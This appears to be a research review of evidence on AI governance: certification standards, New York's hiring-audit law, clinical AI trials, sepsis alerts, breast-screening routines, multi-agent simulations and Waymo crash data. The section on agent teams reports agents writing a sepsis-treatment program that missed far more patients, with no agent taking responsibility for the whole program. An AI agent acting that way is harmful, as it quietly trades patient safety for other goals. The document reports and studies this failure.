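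Other research measures whether staff take responsible-AI actions, but not whether those actions improve outcomes. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, found that the odds of taking each of several such actions were roughly two to four times as high where leaders were committed to responsible AI. The product managers reported their own actions, and some told interviewers that their company's practice differed from its principles.

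### A simulated test of the NIST framework

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tested the NIST framework on simulated employees. They asked GPT-5.5 to play four roles at a lender, from senior executive to the person who runs the system, and to apply the framework to difficult cases, including a loan refusal with a weak justification and staff who relied too much on the AI. A language model then scored the 120 responses.

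Every response turned the framework into sensible work for the role. Only 57 connected that work to someone with the authority to make a decision and carry it back to the staff, which the researchers count as value for governance. All 30 responses from senior executives made this connection, compared with 3 of 30 from the people who ran the systems. Only 22 responses also included a concrete way of making harm less likely or less severe.

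Responses plausibly reduced risk in 17 of 60 cases when the AI was a model that scored loan applications, but in only 5 of 60 when it was a chatbot-like assistant for loan officers. None of the 20 responses about over-reliance on the assistant plausibly reduced risk. Managers can adjust the thresholds for a score, but it is much harder to correct an assistant's influence on what staff notice and write down.

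Simons and Broniatowski do not claim to predict how real employees behave, and their results may partly reflect how language models write about companies. Their distinction is still useful. After the night the oxygen reading froze, a hospital technician could complete every form the framework suggests, and the feed could freeze again because nobody who controls a budget had read the forms.

### Why researchers lack the data

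Researchers running a matched study need to know which organisations hold a certificate and since when. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) reports that this is hard to find out for ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate database IAF CertSearch does not let users list the certificates issued by a given certifier. The British accreditation body's public register had no entry mentioning the standard nine months after a certifier announced its accreditation by that body. Tesseract Academy has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells checks on such claims, but it published its method and data.

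The audits behind the certificates also differ. Certifiers could sell certificates from December 2023, but the standard that defines a competent certifier for AI appeared only in July 2025. A study that pooled certificates from before and after July 2025 could be combining the results of two kinds of audit.

Data on failures are no better. An EU policy adviser interviewed for *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) said better tools are needed to track how risks change over time. Public incident databases can't fill this gap because of the selection bias that Mumtaz and colleagues warn about.

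### Workplace safety certificates

The best comparison is OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that became the basis for ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it prescribes processes and sets no maximum number of failures. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) linked lists of certified American workplaces from some of the largest certifiers to injury records held by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

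The workplaces that sought certificates already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, which is a selection effect. The researchers then matched workplaces by propensity score, the estimated probability that a workplace with given characteristics would seek certification, and compared changes over time. Certification reduced injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%, and cases in which a worker had to change jobs or do restricted work by 24%.

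The data were unusually good. Ten certifiers supplied details of just over 1,300 certifications, according to the podcast *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*. *The Future in Focus*, from the certifier LRQA, notes that some earlier studies had data only for whole companies, even when only some of their sites were certified. Averaging over certified and uncertified sites can hide a real effect.

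Employers fill in the injury records themselves, so certified workplaces might have recorded fewer injuries without becoming safer. If they had mainly stopped recording minor injuries such as cuts and bruises, the cases that led to restricted work should have fallen by less than the total, but they fell by slightly more. It is harder to rule out that a safety-minded manager arrived around the time of certification and caused the improvement.

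### Two studies to set beside it

Few studies of OHSAS 18001 look at injuries (Heras-Saizarbitoria et al., 2019). One that does, *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2015), examined 998 injuries at three certified and three uncertified companies in Iran. Injuries fell significantly at one certified company but not at the other two, and the combined analysis found no effect.

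Even the success is doubtful. The company's rate fell from an average of 15.9 injuries per 100 employees a year before certification to 4.9 afterwards, but it had already dropped from 20.3 in 1999 to 15.9 in 2001, the year before certification. Some of the later fall may have continued that trend.

The failures are just as hard to interpret. Another of the certified companies averaged between eight and nine injuries a year, and its annual count varied from 3 to 18. A 20% reduction would have prevented fewer than two injuries a year, too few to distinguish from that variation. The Iranian study therefore does not contradict the American estimate, but it shows that certification does not guarantee fewer injuries at any particular company. It also shows that a hospital could not judge the effect of its certification from its own accident figures. Ghahramani and Summala also suspect that some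 injuries may have been deliberately left unregistered, especially after certification.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, compared 211 certified American manufacturers with similar companies and found that the certified companies' safety, sales, productivity and profits improved relative to the others. Safety improved more at companies with complex operations, measured by research spending and by the number of employees relative to assets. It also improved more at companies with small inventories, which they took as a sign of tight coupling because there is little stock to absorb a delay. Volatile inventories, their other sign of tight coupling, did not predict safety.

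This seems to favour the high-reliability researchers over Charles Perrow, who thought better management could not make complex, tightly coupled systems safe. It also suggests that a hospital has more to gain from an orderly process if its assistant assigns beds and diverts ambulances than if it only sorts a list. But Lo and colleagues measured safety by violations of safety rules, not by injuries. Two years before certification, the companies they studied averaged 0.089 violations per 10,000 employees a year, about a seventh of the industry's rate. At that rate, a company with 10,000 employees has about one violation every eleven years. The companies therefore had very few violations left to prevent, and violation counts are almost no evidence about the rare disasters that concerned Perrow.

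### How far this carries over to AI

The OHSAS result makes it reasonable to expect that a process standard can do some good, but the 20% figure is not a reliable forecast for ISO/IEC 42001 because AI failures can be harder to identify than workplace injuries. Workers know when they have broken an arm, the law defines which injuries an employer must record, and a large factory has enough injuries each year to show a trend. If the assistant ranks a patient too low, the patient may recover without anyone noticing the error, and two hospitals may disagree about whether the ranking was a failure.

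When many failures go unnoticed, an organisation that improves can even appear to get worse. Suppose a hospital makes 100 serious ranking errors a year and notices 20 of them. It then adopts the standard and cuts its errors to 80, but notices 40 of them because it now checks patients' later outcomes. Its recorded failures have doubled although its patients are safer. A similar hospital that adopted the standard only on paper would still record about 20 errors, so it would wrongly appear to be the safer of the two.

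ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, is a closer parallel to AI management standards because organisations also fail to notice some break-ins. Comparing the breaches that certified and uncertified companies report can therefore mislead in the same way.

A factory owner also has more control over the hazard than a hospital using a provider's AI model. The owner can put a guard on a machine. The hospital can reject old oxygen readings but can't retrain the model, so certifying the hospital alone addresses only some of the causes of harm.

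### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City offers a test of compulsory AI audits. Its Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

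The audit required by Local Law 144 compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, New York City's Local Law 144, because it covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software, and only one may have to audit it. Employers judge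 for themselves whether the law covers their use.

If 39 of the 391 employers had used a tool that the law covers, nearly half of them would have complied. If 235 had used one, the share would have been only about one in thirteen. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer to the truth. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, where the lack of a published audit doesn't show whether an employer broke the law. The employer may have had no such tool, been waiting for an auditor, or kept its audit private.

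The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, if it applies once a day, and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a bad audit result may therefore prefer to risk the fine rather than publish the result. This selection effect could help explain why nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8.

### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Most audits reported no result suggesting a violation of the 0.8 rule, but many lacked data on some applicants' race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues show that including those applicants could often change whether an audit suggests a violation. In the example above, suppose the tool had also rejected 40 applicants who did not state their sex. If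 all were women, the selection rate for women would be 40/140, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.57.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Most employers rent their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's training data. A hospital's auditor would have the same difficulty with a triage model that runs on a provider's servers.

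Researchers cannot easily track the tools over time either. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some companies replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address. As a result, nobody has been able to show whether the law made hiring fairer.

### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it ineffective. Enforcement depended mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

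The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These companies had published something, so they were probably among the more conscientious.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to look much beyond complaints. This is weak reassurance, because most test complaints did not reach the department. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and it agreed to interview companies and watch demonstrations of their tools. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

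Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) described a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, a research division and a focus on algorithmic decisions. If many more audits appear without a change in the law, that will suggest weak enforcement was a large part of the problem.

Few employers can be shown to have carried out the audits required by the New York law, so its first years are poor evidence about what audits can achieve. They are better evidence about badly designed legal duties. The EU AI Act is clearer about whether it covers a triage assistant, but like the New York law, it sets no minimum result.

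### Compliance on paper

Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible parts of a rule, such as a policy, a committee or a certificate, without changing how the work is done. It need not be dishonest, and the managers who commissioned the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft seem to have believed in that safety case.

Lo and colleagues' data give some idea of how to tell symbolic from real change. Safety and productivity began to improve while companies were preparing for certification, but sales rose only after they were certified. If the certificate had only impressed customers, sales would have risen and nothing else would have changed. Certification apparently both attracted customers and gave companies a reason to reorganise.

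Several features are supposed to keep a standard from becoming mere paperwork. Lo and colleagues cite the view that regular visits from an outside assessor make backsliding less likely. Ghahramani and Summala point to committed managers and employee involvement. Simons and Broniatowski stress that people who see a problem need a way to reach someone who can fund the solution. Gerchick and colleagues want a central archive and a standard format so that outsiders can compare audits. The Comptroller's findings also support having a regulator that actively looks for violations. The evidence for these features is mostly case histories and correlations, so it is not known which matter most.

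For a hospital, the most promising feature of an audit may be that the auditor tests the system as well as reading about it. She could disconnect the monitor feed on a practice list to see whether the assistant withholds its scores, then ask a night nurse to find the paper forms. A hospital can't pass such a test just by having a well-written policy, but it can rehearse for a scheduled visit, so the auditor should arrive unannounced. Someone other than the hospital should also choose and pay her.

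### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could recruit 200 hospitals that use a triage assistant and want ISO/IEC 42001 certification. They would fund 100, chosen at random, to start at once and ask the rest to wait two years. Because every hospital wants the certificate and chance decides who goes first, a difference between the groups could not be due to one group being keener on certification.

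Outside doctors would read a random sample of patient records, without knowing which group a hospital was in, and judge whether each patient had been in the right place on the list. The researchers could not rely on the hospitals' own incident reports, because certification is likely to change what they report. Unannounced exercises would add a second measure, such as how many minutes staff take to notice a frozen feed.

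Suppose 5% of patients are in the wrong place and certification would reduce that to 4%, the same 20% improvement as in the workplace study. If all hospitals in a group had the same true error rate, the doctors would need to read about 6,700 records per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. But hospitals differ, and if their true error rates typically lie between 3% and 7%, the doctors would need about 205 records from each of the 200 hospitals, or 41,000 in total. With only 100 hospitals, no number of records would be enough, because chance differences between the two groups of hospitals would hide the effect. Also measuring every hospital's error rate before the study starts would reduce these numbers.

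The trial would still not show whether the standard or the funding helped. A third group could receive the same money for nurses and monitoring without working towards a certificate. If that group did equally well, hospitals could do without the audits.

A cheaper study could follow Viswanathan and colleagues. Certifiers would share their client lists under a confidentiality agreement, and researchers would match certified hospitals with uncertified ones and sample the records of both. The delay to the EU AI Act also gives researchers time to measure error rates before its duties for triage systems begin. Exempt older systems could then serve as a comparison group. The comparison would be imperfect because providers with weak products have the most reason to sell before the deadline.

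## Trials and comparisons of whole deployed systems

Researchers have also tested measures other than certificates that a hospital can add to a model, such as coaching the staff who use it or changing who reads which scan. Some of these tests involved tens of thousands of patients.

### Why it helps to hold the model fixed

Suppose a hospital group replaces its triage model and, in the same month, makes alerts stay on until a nurse accepts the patient. Missed emergencies then fall from 40 to 24 per 1,000 urgent patients. The group can't tell which change helped unless some departments make only one of them.

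| Missed per 1,000 urgent patients | Old alerts | Alerts that stay on |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 28 |
| New model | 36 | 24 |

The new alerts prevent 12 misses with either model, while the new model prevents 4. A hospital that bought the new model but kept its old alerts would get a quarter of the improvement it would get from changing both.

Resilience by design concerns everything around the model, so the most informative comparisons are within a row of this table, where the model stays the same and the system changes. Few real services can be compared this cleanly. The table below starts with the evidence that comes closest.

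| Evidence | What stays the same | What differs | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of AI agents | Model and task | Number of agents, roles and rules | Simulated |
| Breast screening in Scotland | AI tool and scans | Who reads which scan | Real scans, mostly simulated routines |
| Clinics in Kenya, before and after coaching | Model | Coaching, speed and prompts | Real |
| Sepsis alerts | Model | How quickly staff respond | Real |
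| Breast screening in Sweden | Clinics and radiologists | AI with a new reading routine, or neither | Real, randomised |
| Robotaxis | Cities and types of road | The whole service, or human drivers | Real |

### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of a tool called AI Consult at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year of practice. The officer makes every decision, but OpenAI's GPT-4o checks each part of the patient's record as the officer completes it. The screen then shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer may ignore, or a red warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

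Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, and 108 doctors rated a random sample of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it.

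The doctors judged written records, and the tool encourages clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Two doctors rating the same visit also agreed only modestly more often than they would by chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit with the tool and 13.0 without it. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 4.3% of the others did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

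### The same model before and after coaching

For the first month, Penda trained clinicians to use the tool but did little to encourage its use. It also ran the tool invisibly for the comparison group to see which warnings those clinicians would have received. At first, both groups left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, so showing the warnings made little difference.

Penda then appointed an experienced user at each clinic to coach colleagues, and told clinicians how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The rate of unresolved warnings fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at about 40% among the others. Most of the tool's effects on errors also grew.

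| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The model was GPT-4o throughout, so a better model can't explain the change, but coaching isn't the only other possible explanation. During the first month, Penda also revised the prompts and warning thresholds, and rewrote the software because answers had become slow when many clinicians used it at once. Clinicians were also gaining practice. A rough calculation from the published ranges suggests that a change in treatment errors this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The fall in unresolved warnings is stronger evidence that something other than the model made a difference.

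An infant who later died came to a clinic during the first month with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult issued several red warnings that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Red warnings did not appear reliably at that stage, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

The share of visits in which a clinician's first entry triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and hardly changed among the others. Those with the tool apparently learned to avoid common mistakes before it pointed them out, although nobody tested whether they kept the habit without it.

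### A later trial with patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested AI Consult again at 16 Penda clinics. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts.

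Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. The two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The result makes a large benefit unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one because few treatments failed in either group.

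Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes, and experts more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Penda added no incentives to use the tool this time. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and partly followed 57.3%.

The missing incentives may not explain the disappointing main result, because the 2025 study also found no clear benefit to patients, even with coaching, and the two studies used different measures of success. To find out what coaching adds, Penda could give every clinic the same version of the tool and coach staff at a random half of them.

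### What sepsis alerts had already shown

Many American hospitals used a model from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model against about 38,000 hospital stays. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

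A 2022 study followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals that used a different system, developed at Johns Hopkins University. The system had flagged all of them before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill they were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Because the same model flagged every patient, the study compares how clinicians responded to its alerts. But these responses were not assigned at random. Clinicians may have reacted faster when sepsis was easy to recognise or the ward was quiet, and those patients might have done better anyway.

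In 2024, Michigan researchers found that Epic's model performed much worse when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection. The earlier results had partly reflected what doctors already suspected. A hospital that tests a triage model on past records could overestimate the model's performance in the same way if the records include measurements that a nurse took because she was worried.

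A trial at five Saudi hospitals, published in December 2024, provided stronger evidence that alerts can save lives. The hospitals switched on electronic sepsis alerts ward by ward in random order, and the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts. A simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state triggered them. The trial shows that even a crude rule can be useful when staff act on its alerts, but it compared alerts only with no alerts, so we can't tell from it whether a trained model would have done better.

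### Changing who reads which scan

Two radiologists normally read every scan in European breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which scans needed both (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The software scored each scan from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read scans that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans with higher scores, and radiologists looked at these marks after reading the scan themselves. Two radiologists read the 342 scans that the software failed to analyse, so the trial had a working fallback.

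Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, add the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. The number of these interval cancers is the closest available measure of how many cancers screening missed, though some may have grown after the scan.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
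| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, without significantly more false alarms. This is unusually good evidence because the trial was randomised.

The result for missed cancers is weaker than "fewer missed cancer cases", the headline claim of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with the new routine, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to show that the new routine was no more than 20% worse than the old one, and they did.

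The share of all these cancers that screening caught rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of the rise comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. But most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and the number of low-grade, non-invasive growths did not increase, which suggests that many of the finds were useful. Results from the next round of screening would help show how many were.

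In MASAI, radiologists got a risk score and marks on the scans as well as a lighter workload, so the trial can't separate the benefit of sorting the scans from that of marking them.

### One AI tool in 17 routines

In a Scottish study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran one AI tool on the scans of 10,889 women and compared 17 ways of using it. In the one they ran live, two radiologists read each scan as usual, and the AI could then flag scans they had passed for another look. This led to 11 additional cancer diagnoses. The researchers simulated most of the others from the recorded decisions.

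| Use of the AI | Cancers found | Women called back | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests another look after two radiologists pass a scan | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Replaces the second radiologist when it and the first see no problem | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Both | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

The same tool could therefore add work or remove more than a third of it, depending on the routine and threshold chosen. A hospital that knew only the tool's accuracy would have little idea which result to expect. The simulations assume that radiologists would read just as carefully if they knew the AI was the only other reader, but they might not.

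Pooling trials of different routines hides such differences. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) calculated an average effect on cancer detection from MASAI and two other trials, but advised readers not to use that average because the trials addressed different questions.

The Scottish study also had a failure that no test of the model would have revealed. An old piece of code ended the scanner's session after 30 minutes without activity, so 29% of women's scans never reached the AI. The AI could not read about a tenth of the rest because they fell outside its intended use. The 11 additional cancers amount to 1.0 per 1,000 women whose scans the AI read, but about 0.6 per 1,000 of all the women whose scans should have reached it.

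### AI agents alone and in teams

Researchers can hold a model completely fixed in a simulation. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one AI agent or to a team of agents, made up of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, using artificial patient records. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals. Among 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, and even a program that treated 27 of them and no one else would cost $1,445 per patient.

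Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On the task of building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

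Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. A group chat partly helped some models. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole program and for one programmer to become safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code. Either measure alone gave uneven results.

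The agents' records suggest that teams did worse because each programmer tended to finish its own module and leave the rest to others. As a result, teams less often tested the complete program, noticed that it missed patients or tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but the difference shrank to four points when the researchers compared runs that were alike in these three respects. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that no agent took responsibility for the whole program.

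A higher safety score is not always better, though. A program that recommended treatment for every patient would catch all the sepsis cases but be useless for deciding whom to treat. The researchers use the single agent's compromise as their standard, but someone who cared more about cost might prefer the team's.

### Agents with different users

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each serve a different person. In one simulation, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic. An attempt succeeds only if the urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the displaced patient gets a new one. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 57% of cases, while a single agent serving everyone succeeded in 93%. With Claude Opus 5, the figures were 70% and 85%.

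In 80% of the cases that the Opus 5 teams missed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information was often not the problem. More communication did not solve it either, since Opus 5 teams that could share notes but not send messages did better than teams that could do both.

Clearer procedures raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3% across all the clinic scenarios. The researchers told each agent to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from any caller, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The single agent reached 84.3% without these instructions and might have improved with them too.

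Having a leader helped teams that shared a computing budget but made little difference in group orders and bookings. There, letting only a leader check out rescued 47% of failed Opus 5 attempts, compared with 45% when the researchers just ran them again. These attempts failed because agents often checked out before reading their messages. Software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73%.

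These results support finding out how a team fails before choosing a remedy, as in a hazard analysis. Adding a safety lead makes sense if nobody checks the whole system, but does little if the problem is an unread message. Both studies are simulations, and the size of the effects in a hospital that used several agents is unknown.

### Waymo's crash record

Robotaxis provide the largest comparison of a complete AI service with the people it replaces. By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo figures reported by the trade newsletter EVwire, they had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads, 82% fewer that set off an airbag, and 82% fewer that injured anyone.

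| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 |
| Airbag set off | 373 | 67 |
| Any injury | 862 | 155 |

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo's researchers compare its crash rates with those of human drivers, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. They calculate the human rates by dividing crashes in police records by the miles people drive in the same types of vehicle, on the same types of road and in the same places as Waymo. The data on Waymo's crashes come from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator.

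The difference is too large to be luck. Even with only three serious crashes, the reduction is between about 82% and 99% after allowing for chance, if the benchmark is right. Results for single cities can be much less certain. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the miles its cars drove in Atlanta, while its cars had none. An average driver would also have none over that distance about 30% of the time.

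There are several reasons for caution about the benchmark. Police never hear of many minor crashes, and Waymo says it can't reliably compare crashes that change a car's speed by less than one mile an hour, which make up 45% of the crashes it reports. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. A sober driver in a new car with automatic braking would do better. Waymo also made the calculation itself, although it publishes its data so that others can check it.

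Deaths are harder to compare. The self-driving expert Philip Koopman has long argued that robotaxis have driven too few miles to show that they kill fewer people. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so average drivers would cause about three deaths in 220 million miles. One or two deaths more or fewer would greatly change the comparison. Crash rates also leave out other harms, such as the delay Waymo's cars caused to an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout.

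The record is still strong evidence that the service as a whole prevents injuries. But the service combines sensors, maps, driving software, remote assistants, mechanics, limits on where the cars may go, and managers who take them off the road before a storm, and Waymo keeps changing these parts. The reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% in Waymo's previous update to 94%, but the software, the cities and the fleet had all changed, and the difference was small enough to be chance.

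The total therefore doesn't show whether Waymo could safely halve its remote staff, or whether a competitor with the same sensors would do as well. Waymo could investigate the first question without putting anyone at risk by replaying recorded trips in a simulator, with the same version of the driving software but without the remote staff's advice, and counting how many end in a crash.
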